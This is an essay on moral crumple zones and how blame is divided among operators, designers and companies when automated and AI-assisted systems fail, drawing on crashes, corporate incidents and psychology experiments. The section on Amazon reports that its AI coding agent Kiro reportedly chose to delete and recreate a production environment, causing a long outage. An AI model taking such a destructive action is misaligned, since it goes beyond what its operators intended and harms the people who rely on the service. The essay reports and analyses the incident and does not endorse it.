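A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it. A moral crumple zone can hide such a gap, because people who can't find anyone to blame may blame the nearest operator. But a moral crumple zone can also exist without a gap. After the Uber crash, the NTSB identified many failings at the company, so people other than the driver could fairly have answered for them.

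Moral outsourcing shifts blame from people to the machine. Air Canada attempted this after its chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity that it was not responsible for. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Blaming the software and blaming the employee who approved it are less opposed than they look, because a company might benefit from either.

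### A three-part test

Elish's definition and the Therac-25 comparison imply a test for a moral crumple zone, though she does not state one. The person blamed must have had limited control over the failure and received blame out of proportion to that control. Some structure, such as a rule, contract, interface or record, must also have shielded people who had more control.

Each part of the definition excludes some cases. The Therac-25 technicians had very little control, but they didn't get much blame. A driver who deliberately rams another car may get a great deal of blame, but he had control. If a newspaper accuses the wrong engineer and corrects the story the next day, she has suffered an injustice, but the way the system was set up didn't cause it.

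The shield is the easiest part to overlook. For Flight 447, the shield was the certification standard under which the autopilot counted as working. At the pharmacy, it could be an incident form with a field for the approver's name but none for the manager who set her workload.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon may be a case from software, although some of the facts are in dispute. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, had caused an outage at its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's summary of both sides, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also quoted a senior AWS employee, who described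 this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". The company said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. It also said the event affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

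These accounts are largely compatible. An agent can delete an environment only if it has permission, so Kiro may have made a terrible choice using permissions it should never have had. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call the choice or the permissions the cause.

The "user" had a good deal of control if they had set up the permissions, because narrower ones would have prevented the deletion, but much less if they were an engineer who had inherited the permissions and given Kiro an ordinary task. Medsker and Virmani treat the outage as a plain moral crumple zone, in which an engineer took the blame for a failure that "no human could have prevented". That overstates the evidence. Perhaps nobody could have interrupted Kiro once it started, but a person had decided beforehand what it was allowed to do, as they point out elsewhere in the same essay.

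It is also hard to show that the blame was out of proportion. Amazon's statement doesn't name the user or mention any punishment. The press also didn't simply defend the technology, as Elish's cases would lead one to expect. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* focused on the company's decision to fault people.

The evidence for a shield is stronger. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells agentic tools to its cloud customers. This gives Amazon a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the tool worked and the user erred, though the explanation could still be true.

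### The disputed sign-off rule

In March the Financial Times reported further outages on Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out for six hours. The newspaper also reported the senior sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, which The Decoder repeated as fact. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports the same denial.

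Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

This account spreads responsibility more widely than the one Amazon gave in February. The company still describes the cause as user error and unrelated to AI, but it accepts that its own systems let the error spread. The engineer could perhaps have checked the advice, so she had some control over the mistake, but much less over how many shoppers it affected. Amazon again named nobody, and it is unclear whether anyone faced consequences.

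Roytburg also describes two reports that cast some doubt on Amazon's account. The Financial Times, which had seen two drafts of an internal document, said that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had disappeared before the meeting about the outages. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Neither report proves that the sign-off rule existed, since controlled friction could equally mean more tests or a slower rollout. Amazon says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

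The most important facts for judging the engineers' position remain unknown. In its statements, Amazon doesn't say who set up the permissions in December, or whether the engineer using Kiro knew how broad they were. Medsker and Virmani say the agent didn't request anyone's approval, which Amazon neither confirms nor denies. It is also unclear whether the engineer in the March incident had any reason to distrust the wiki.

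No one disputes that Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, after the December outage. This may well be sensible, and a reviewer with time and expertise could have noticed that Kiro's permissions were too broad. But if the reviewer gets only 12 minutes and a summary, the main effect could be to add another person's name to the record of the next outage.

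### The work nobody sees

Medsker and Virmani think Elish's account is incomplete because it begins with the failure. The people around an automated system constantly correct its mistakes before they cause failures, so everyone else sees only a reliable system. Medsker and Virmani draw on Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's research into "ghost work", the hidden labour that people such as data annotators and content moderators do behind apparently automatic services. On this view, the workers who would be blamed for a failure also get no credit for preventing one.

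The pharmacy's approver stops 20 harmful releases a year and misses 180. The 20 never reach a patient, so they produce no incident reports, and the pipeline's record looks better than it should. Her name is on all 180 that she misses. A manager who counted only incidents would see all her mistakes but not the releases she stopped. He might decide that she adds nothing and abolish her job, and the number of harmful releases that go out would then rise from 180 to 200 a year.

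Medsker and Virmani claim that such corrective work prevents most failures, but they offer no measurement of it, and the proportion surely varies. This approver prevents one in ten failures. Their point about credit doesn't depend on the proportion, only on the company recording harm that occurs and not harm that somebody averted.

They are also suspicious of mandatory human review, which they think often gives an organisation both a legal defence and a moral crumple zone. Kroll and colleagues have a similar worry about AI safety methods that rely on operators and users to notice risks after release. They argue that many current approaches end up "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to the people who use the product.

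### When the operator really is at fault

The Uber crash is an awkward case for Elish because Vasquez, the safety driver, could easily have done better. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. That assumption fits the control room operators at Three Mile Island, but it fits Vasquez poorly because she had a television show playing on her phone.

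A defender of Elish could reply that Uber should have expected its safety driver to stop paying attention. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and pointed to research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, especially systems that rarely fail. Uber gave her a job that most people would do badly, took away her colleague and rarely checked on her. But the NTSB also described an earlier part of the same trip, when she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds, as deliberate. Most people's attention would wander on a route they had driven many times, but she chose to put on a TV show.

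An operator can therefore be at fault and still take more than her share of the blame. Vasquez had real control and deserved some blame, but she was the only person criminally charged, even though Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. According to Volvo's simulations, that braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. The NTSB did criticise Uber at length, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state. Vasquez received probation, though she could have gone to prison. The case only partly meets the three-part test, and it shows that the test is better for measuring how blame is divided than for clearing the operator.

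### How little control counts as limited

Elish sets no threshold for "limited control", and her cases vary widely. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked essential facts. The pilots of Flight 447 had the facts, but they had little practice flying without automation, and the alarms misled them. Vasquez needed only to watch the road. If all of them had limited control, the term covers almost everyone who has made a mistake with a complicated machine.

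One way to narrow the idea is to adapt the NTSB's method. Its investigators used the street lighting, the bend in the road and the car's brakes to work out what an attentive driver could have done. A company could likewise ask whether a competent, attentive engineer with the approver's screen and 12 minutes would probably have caught the fault. Such an engineer would probably have missed the fault affecting customers with two prescriptions, but would probably have caught it if the screen had warned that the feature skipped them.

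This comparison assumes an attentive person, but long hours of monitoring wear down attention. Vasquez seems to have had ample control if judged by what an attentive driver could do, but rather less if judged by what a typical driver could do after weeks alone in a car that nearly always drives itself. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. No measurement will fully settle which comparison is fair, because that depends on how much attention an employer is entitled to demand.

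### Famous accidents and newspaper headlines

Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She discusses one counterexample in detail, and there could be many more. Most of her evidence of blame comes from the press, and a headline about human error doesn't mean that anyone was dismissed or convicted. She acknowledges this, describing her subject as cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, rather than legal liability. She argues that these perceptions can influence official reports and courts, and that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. Both are plausible, but her cases don't establish how often either happens.

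The concept's history gives it some support. Elish presented an early version of the paper in 2015, so she did not build the concept around the Uber crash, and the early response to the crash fitted it well. Before investigators had published anything, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The fuller record of the crash gives the concept more mixed support, as does the coverage of Amazon.

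Real accidents also differ in too many ways to isolate what makes people blame an operator. The Therac-25 technicians had less information than the pilots of Flight 447, but their accidents also became public more slowly and involved a more obvious defect, so the comparison cannot show which difference spared them blame. A researcher would have to describe the same accident to different people, varying only how much control the operator had, and compare how much they blamed the operator.

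## Whom people blame when a supervised system fails

Psychologists have run experiments much like this, mostly about cars. Awad et al. (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver meant to step in when the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

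In the first study, 786 US residents read about two crashes. In one, the main driver was safely on course until the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed towards a pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing. The second crash is closer to an approver's position, because an approver who lets a bad release through has also failed to stop a mistake that began elsewhere.

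Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give these averages for the second crash:

| Main driver and backup | Main driver's rating | Backup driver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person, backed up by a person | 74 | 74 |
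| Person, backed up by a machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, backed up by a person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine, backed up by a machine | 68 | 69 |

A person backing up a machine was rated 73, almost the same as a person backing up another person. The machine's rating varied much more with its partner. As the main driver, it was rated 68 when the backup was another machine but only 57 when the backup was a person, although it did exactly the same thing in both cases.

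These averages support one half of Elish's claim better than the other. The person did not get extra blame because the other driver was a machine. But the machine got less blame because a person was there, which is close to Elish's idea that the operator protects the technology's reputation. If the result carries over to software, the pharmacy's customers might blame its pipeline less because it has an approver, even if she never stops a release.

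The size of the effect is uncertain. Awad and Levine estimate the gap between the person's rating and the machine's at about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of their first two studies. The gap was 11 points in a later study of 375 people and under 3 points in the largest study, which had 2,000. Even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would hardly matter in a real dispute.

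When only the backup driver made a mistake, participants gave that driver between 81 and 87 points, whether it was a person or a machine. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found much the same in three studies with 628 participants, covering medicine and military decisions as well as cars. In its stories, the person and the machine acted independently, and people blamed whichever had violated a norm. This counts against the idea that people are simply biased towards blaming humans.

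An approver doesn't act independently of the pipeline, though. Her job is to catch its mistakes, so when she misses one, people can say that she has violated a norm too. How much they blame her then depends largely on which norms the company has written down. If the pharmacy's policy requires her to fully review every change, she probably breaks it dozens of times a day, and people who assign blame for norm violations will blame her.

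### Blame for a crash the driver could hardly avoid

Awad and Levine's first two studies did not vary how hard it would have been for the backup driver to step in. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) looked at this more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. When it met an unfamiliar situation, it prompted its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to, and the car crashed.

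Each participant read one of five versions of the story. In one, Robyn had been watching the road throughout. In the others, Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they still held Robyn mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Participants who rated Robyn's ability ten points higher assigned Robyn less than one extra point of responsibility, a difference statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

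It also made no clear difference to participants whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or had just stopped concentrating. That distinction seemed to matter in the Uber case, where the safety driver had chosen to put on a television show.

Beckers and colleagues use the term "culpability gap" for cases where people blame someone more than her ability to change the outcome justifies. Unlike a responsibility gap, a culpability gap can exist even when somebody else could fairly answer for the harm. People could easily blame an approver too much, for example, and put very little blame on the managers who set her workload.

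The size of the gap depends on a debatable benchmark. Beckers and colleagues assume that a driver's responsibility should not exceed her ability, so a driver who scores 40 for ability should score at most 40 for responsibility. They call the comparison qualitative, and it is hard to see why the two scales should match point for point.

A more serious problem is that Robyn had stopped paying attention and so was less able to take over. A drunk driver is also less able to brake, but people don't excuse him for it. Many participants seem to have reasoned this way, writing that the driver had chosen to use the car, should have expected it to fail and should have followed the manual.

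The pharmacy's approver has only 12 minutes per release because her managers set that limit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge her for lacking time. It is more relevant to a fault she misses at half past four because she can no longer concentrate. People might well blame her for that, even though most people would have lost concentration by then too.

A few participants mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, and they gave the driver less responsibility. This suggests that people might judge more leniently if they knew how badly humans monitor automation. But these participants may have been more lenient to begin with, and Beckers and colleagues did not test whether giving people this information changes their judgments.

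### A nurse, the IT staff and the board

In Robyn's story, only a driver, a car and a manufacturer could be blamed. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two experiments whose scenarios more closely resemble an organisation. In both, an AI system at a hospital wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. Across the two experiments, 780 participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

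The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. She either had to authorise each decision (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop) or had no part in the decision (out of the loop). Participants rated her about equally when she was in or on the loop. When she was out of the loop, her rating differed from both by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and was almost certainly lower.

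An approver is in the loop. If the pharmacy let every release go ahead automatically unless she stopped it, she would be on the loop instead. This might help her, because she could spend an hour on one worrying release and ignore the rest. But if people judged her as they judged the nurse, they would blame her about as much for the releases she ignored.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions, meaning that it responded to the right reasons and somebody understood it. When the system did not meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but the nurse's rating hardly changed. The effect on the IT staff and the board was fairly small by the usual conventions, although the abstract describes it as pronounced. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3% in the board's,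 once the other factors are set aside.

This is awkward for Elish's argument and bad for the nurse. Participants who learned about the bad design did blame the people behind it, so the nurse did little to shield them. In the accidents Elish describes, such facts often reached the public late. Publishing them sooner might therefore lead people to blame the designers, but it might not help the operator.

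Meier and colleagues, by contrast, found in their third study that blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. In the nurse experiments, blaming the system more did not reduce blame for the nurse, perhaps because she had failed at her own task however bad the system was. That explanation is untested, and the nurse experiments are preliminary. According to the abstract, the results will cover 3,700 participants in total, which should show whether the pattern holds outside one story about a hospital.

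### How delegating to a machine can reduce blame

In some circumstances a machine seems to protect the person who uses it from blame. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with real money and 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would decide another participant's bonus. The substitute was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had set the algorithm to make mistakes at the same rate as the people in the room.

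Participants could also raise or cut the pay of whoever had made this choice for them by up to 40 units (€4). When the bonus was lost, participants in the machine group gave an average of 12.96 units to a person who had delegated and 8.53 to one who had relied on their own work. In the human group, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The averages are all positive, so the "lower punishment" the researchers describe was in practice a reward about 44 cents larger. The difference in the machine group is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues also report no direct test of whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person, although their conclusion depends on that comparison.

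If the effect is real, it seems to contradict Elish, because the machine's involvement reduced a person's blame. But that person had handed the task over and was not supervising it. At the pharmacy, this describes the manager who chose the automated pipeline better than the approver. Both findings could be true, in which case automation would protect the manager from blame but not the approver.

Feier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hill, in which people shifted blame by delegating even when the person they delegated to was effectively powerless. A manager who gives one approver the final decision on 40 releases a day is doing something similar, intentionally or not.

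In contrast, Shank and colleagues found that people blame a human who monitors an AI system less than one who works without AI. This is hard to reconcile with Awad and Levine's finding that backup drivers were rated about the same whether they were backing up a person or a machine. How supervising a machine affects a person's blame probably depends on the task and on how the researchers describe it.

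### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Approvers sometimes have to decide whether to overrule an automated warning, and radiologists increasingly do too. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other involved a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

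Each case had five versions, one with no AI and four with different information about what an AI system had found. According to 2 Minute Medicine, each of the 1,334 participants answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if the AI had found it. They judged the radiologist less harshly when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. This is sensible, because a radiologist has good reason to disagree with an AI system that flags many healthy scans.

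The case of the pharmacy's missing emails is different because neither the approver nor the pipeline found anything wrong. If a test had failed and the approver had released the feature anyway, an investigator who saw only the failed test would probably judge her harshly. An investigator who knew that the test gave false alarms several times a week might not, so the approver would benefit if the pipeline recorded them.

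In a follow-up experiment, reported in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who wrongly found no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and nearly 75% of participants found that this fell short of the duty of care. The figure dropped to 53% in the other version, where the radiologist looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

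Both radiologists missed the same bleed, so the extra look didn't help the patient. Jurors may still be right to give credit for it, because a duty of care concerns how people behave, and a careful person can be wrong. But an approver could learn that even a token review might reduce her blame. If she opened the code for a minute before looking at the test results, the record would show an independent review, although a minute is far too short to understand 600 lines.

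### How overseers judge themselves

These participants were all judging somebody else, whereas *Don't blame me*, the experiment with drones, asked people how responsible they felt for a failure of their own. Its 274 participants each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone with a problem and had up to seven seconds per video to choose a remedy. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six possible actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the last, every action led to a crash, so every participant had a failure to judge.

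People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The people with one action didn't hold the AI's developer more responsible, so it is unclear who, if anyone, they thought bore the rest of the responsibility.

The same group also made the most accurate choices in the first nine videos. The design almost guaranteed this, because the AI system left them only the correct action to click. Their accuracy therefore reflected the system's. If the system had regularly left them only a wrong action, as it did in the tenth video, they would have had no way to save the drone.

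They could reject every action, but this could not save the drone either, and they did so in only about 3% of their decisions. The pharmacy's approver is better off than they were if her refusal stops a release. But she might feel much like the one-action group if the pipeline presents one recommended release after another and she has no time to find grounds for refusing.

After a bad release, the approver might honestly say that she had no real choice, but observers may disagree. A manager might point out that she could have clicked "Reject". Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility away from the driver when a car had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over. Participants in their own research, however, did not shift responsibility away from a driver who could take over in principle but was badly placed to do so.

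Overseers and observers therefore both seem to judge responsibility more by whether a person had any choice than by how good the choice was. The drone overseers felt less responsible only when they had a single action available, and the nurse's rating changed greatly only when she was out of the loop. The approver's reject button may be enough for other people to hold her responsible, however little use she can make of it.

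This comparison combines experiments with different tasks and scales. Nobody has shown observers the drone overseers' screens and asked how much blame they would assign, so it is unclear how much the two groups would differ about the same crash.

### From an experiment to a workplace inquiry

Experiments like these are good for finding which details sway people, because different participants get the same story with one detail changed. The results are most useful for predicting how customers, journalists or jurors will react to a short account of a failure. A workplace inquiry differs in several ways, some of which might help the approver.

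None of these experiments tested how engineers judge other engineers. The participants were mostly members of the public. Of the 250 people whom Beckers and colleagues recruited, 201 had never or only rarely driven a partly automated car. The engineers who investigate a bad release may have approved hundreds of releases themselves. They might sympathise with a colleague who trusted the passing checks, or insist that they would have caught the fault.

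The researchers also told participants the facts, including that the driver was daydreaming, whereas the pharmacy's investigators would have to work out what the approver saw and whether she opened the code. Some of them may have designed her screen or set her workload, which would give them a reason to find her at fault. Unlike Robyn, she could also speak for herself.

Participants in these experiments can usually give every party a high blame rating, whereas an inquiry may have to choose one main cause. In most of the experiments a harsh rating also has no consequences for anyone, but somebody may lose a job over an inquiry's findings. The experiment with the logic puzzles did attach money to people's judgements, but how people judge with a few euros at stake is a poor guide to how a manager would treat an employee.

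Each story also describes only one failure. Readers of the story about the missing emails don't learn that the approver had 39 other releases to consider that day. An inquiry could discover this and conclude that nobody could have done the job well. But it could equally discover the other 179 harmful releases she approved that year and hold those against her.

Awad and colleagues argue that their findings hold outside the laboratory. They point to a fatal 2016 crash where neither a Tesla's Autopilot nor its driver noticed a lorry against a bright sky. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for this. The press reaction resembles the experimental results, but Awad and colleagues also give the crash as a reason for doing the study, so it is weak independent support.

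The experiments also leave out most of the people involved in a real release. Even the hospital story, which has the most parties, gives participants only a nurse, two groups and an AI system to consider. At the pharmacy, the engineer who requested the feature, the people who set up the tests and the company that supplied the coding system had all contributed to the failure before the approver saw the release.

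## How responsibility spreads across the stages of a pipeline

When many people contributed to a harmful release, it is hard for a company to decide who should answer for it. This is known as the problem of many hands. A different difficulty arises before the release, when each person checks less carefully because others are checking too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Unclear responsibility and reduced effort are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Four engineers can all work diligently and still produce a failure that is hard to attribute to any of them. Three reviewers might each skim a release because they expect the other two to read it, even if the rules make the senior reviewer answerable for the result.

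### Four people and one missing email

Suppose four people worked on the pharmacy's reminder emails, which then failed to reach customers with two prescriptions. The author didn't mention these customers in his description of the feature because he expected the tests to cover unusual cases. The test owner checked the AI system's tests against his description and found that they matched. She knew the testing tools well but not the customers, so she relied on him to say which kinds of customer mattered.

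The evaluator ran the one-hour trial but relied on the tests to check who should get an email, since that was their purpose. The approver saw that all three had finished their work and approved the release within the 12 minutes she had.

Each of them reasonably relied on somebody else, because a company divides up work so that people don't have to repeat one another's. But the author relied on the test owner to think of unusual customers, the test owner relied on the author to mention them, and nobody had the job of finding out which customers the feature would miss. Trying harder at their own jobs might not have helped, so this is a problem of many hands with little or no diffusion of responsibility.

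### Thompson on personal responsibility

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the same difficulty in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. The usual responses are hierarchical responsibility, which falls on whoever is at the top, and collective responsibility, which falls on the whole group. He argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. At the pharmacy, hierarchical responsibility could mean blaming a head of engineering who had never heard of the reminder emails, while collective responsibility would blame the evaluator as much as the author.

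Thompson preferred to hold officials personally responsible, based on what each caused and how far they acted knowingly and freely. These criteria are close to the control and knowledge conditions. Each criterion has its own kind of excuse, and Thompson examined when these excuses remove responsibility and when they only reduce it.

The approver could say that three other people had a chance to stop the release before her, or that she had no way of knowing about the fault. The first excuse is weak because all four could say something similar, and if it cleared one of them it would clear them all. The second is much stronger for her than for the author. He could have taken a minute or so to look up how many customers had two prescriptions, whereas she would have had to think of the question with 39 other releases to get through that day.

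On this approach, the author and the test owner probably deserve some blame, and the evaluator and the approver very little. The managers who never made anyone responsible for asking the missing question may deserve more than any of them. This is fairer than blaming everyone equally, but every share may be small, and a patient who ran out of medicine could feel that nobody has properly answered for that. If the company puts all the blame on the approver, she becomes a moral crumple zone.

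### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding in societies that depend on computers, and she listed the problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places her among the writers concerned with who must answer for a harm as well as who is legally liable for it.

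*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the four barriers to accountability to cover data-driven systems. One is the problem of many hands. The other three are that developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies can own their products while denying liability, often through terms of service that customers accept with a click.

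In the pharmacy's inquiry, the author might say that every program has bugs, which is true but doesn't show that this one was hard to avoid. The test owner might say that the AI system wrote the tests. The company that supplied the AI system might point to terms that disclaim responsibility for its output.

Only the first barrier depends on the number of people involved. A developer who built and released the feature alone could still blame bugs, the AI system or the supplier's terms. If the pharmacy made one person responsible for the entire pipeline, it would remove only the first barrier.

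### Darley and Latané's bystanders

The classic evidence for diffusion of responsibility is Darley and Latané's (1968) *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which participants overheard what sounded like another person having an epileptic seizure. Each participant believed that either nobody else, one other person or four other people could hear it. Those who thought others were listening felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the seizure. About 85% of those who thought they were the only listener responded during the seizure, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

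These figures describe individuals, though, and the victim needs only one person to act. If five people each independently have a 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 84%, so the victim would be about as safe with five bystanders as with one.

The participants could hear that something was wrong and had to decide whether to act. The pharmacy's staff have to spend time checking before they know whether anything is wrong, and 98% of the releases that reach the approver are harmless. That probably makes it even easier to leave the checking to somebody else.

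### What three checks are worth

If one checker catches half of all faults, three who work independently should miss only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if each relies on the other two and catches only 20%, together they miss 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), slightly more than the 50% one careful checker would miss alone.

This example depends on a steep fall in effort, because three checkers who each catch more than about 21% of errors still do better than one who catches half, although the company pays three people. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

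How much slack a company can tolerate also depends on how good one checker is. Suppose that sharing the work makes each person catch a quarter fewer faults. If a lone checker catches half of the faults, two together will catch 61%, but if a lone checker catches 90%, two will catch only 89%. A second checker therefore helps most when the task is hard, and may not help at all when one attentive person could do it almost perfectly.

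The arithmetic also holds only if the checkers don't all miss the same faults. If three people read only the AI system's summary, and it omits half of the faults, all three will miss that half however carefully they read.

If the pharmacy added two approvers, and each of the three independently caught 10% of harmful releases, the number that go out each year would fall from 180 to about 146. If all three saw the same screen and missed the same faults, it would stay at 180. If they relied on one another so much that each caught only 3%, it would rise to about 183.

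### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann devised a game that shows how sensible people might each leave a check for someone else to do. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but anyone who acts has to give something up. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) connects the game with Darley and Latané's research.

Suppose N people could investigate a suspicious release. Each gets a benefit b if anybody investigates, and each person who investigates loses c, which is smaller than b. One person alone would always investigate, because b − c is greater than zero. In a larger group, each person would prefer somebody else to do it.

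Let q be the probability that any one person doesn't act. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who doesn't act gets b only if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts, which has a probability of 1 − q^(N−1). In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing it. Acting and not acting must then be worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

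This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people fail to act is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of people | Chance that each person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts tends to 20%. Each new person makes the others cut back by more than the newcomer adds. No one gains from having colleagues either, because each person can expect b − c on average, the same as she would get by always investigating.

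The game also has equilibria in which one person always acts and the others never do. Diekmann (1993) points out that there is one such equilibrium for each player and that groups usually can't reach one without coordination. A company can provide that coordination by assigning the check to a particular person.

The model assumes that people choose at the same time without communicating, that they know how many others there are, that they all face the same cost and benefit, and that one person's action always succeeds. Most of these assumptions don't hold in a pipeline. Its stages happen in order, and if everyone could see what happened at the earlier ones, the approver would investigate whenever nobody else had, because the benefit b is greater than the cost c. Everyone before her could then leave the work to her. In practice, a green tick looks the same whether or not the test owner thought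 hard about the tests, so the approver has to guess whether anyone has investigated, much as she would in the original game.

An investigation can also fail, as most of the approver's 12-minute reviews of harmful releases do. A bad release may hurt the approver more than the evaluator because her name is on it, but a thorough check is also a greater burden for her because other releases are waiting. If that burden outweighs what she expects to gain from the check, she will skip it even when nobody else is involved, so diffusion of responsibility does not explain why she skipped it.

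The model also implies that larger groups are less likely to help at all, whereas Darley and Latané's results suggest that at least one of five bystanders would have helped about as often as a lone bystander. The model correctly predicts that each person does less in a larger group, but its exact percentages are a poor guide to how people in a pipeline will behave.

### Monitoring a machine in pairs

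Experiments on automated systems resemble the approver's work more closely. Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed the plant's reaction chambers. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses by opening the underlying readings. Some did this alone, while others were told that a partner shared the task and that only the team's performance would count.

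People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner averaged 85 each. Each pair covered an average of 125 different diagnoses, but the difference from 112 could be due to chance. The pairs needed 169 checks to do this, so they duplicated a good deal of their work. Because the automated system made no mistakes during the experiment, the results measure people's effort but not how many faults they would catch.

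In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Without that feedback, a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort in shared monitoring.

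The reason people make less effort when they share a task is less clear. In the 2016 experiment, participants with a partner didn't report feeling significantly less motivated or less liable for the result. But *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming study by Alnuaimi and colleagues, with 140 people in 32 teams. In that study, diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people in larger or more dispersed teams made less effort. Perhaps people often don't notice that they are making less effort. If so, an approver's sincere assurance that she doesn't rely on the tests is weak evidence.

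### Checking after a robot

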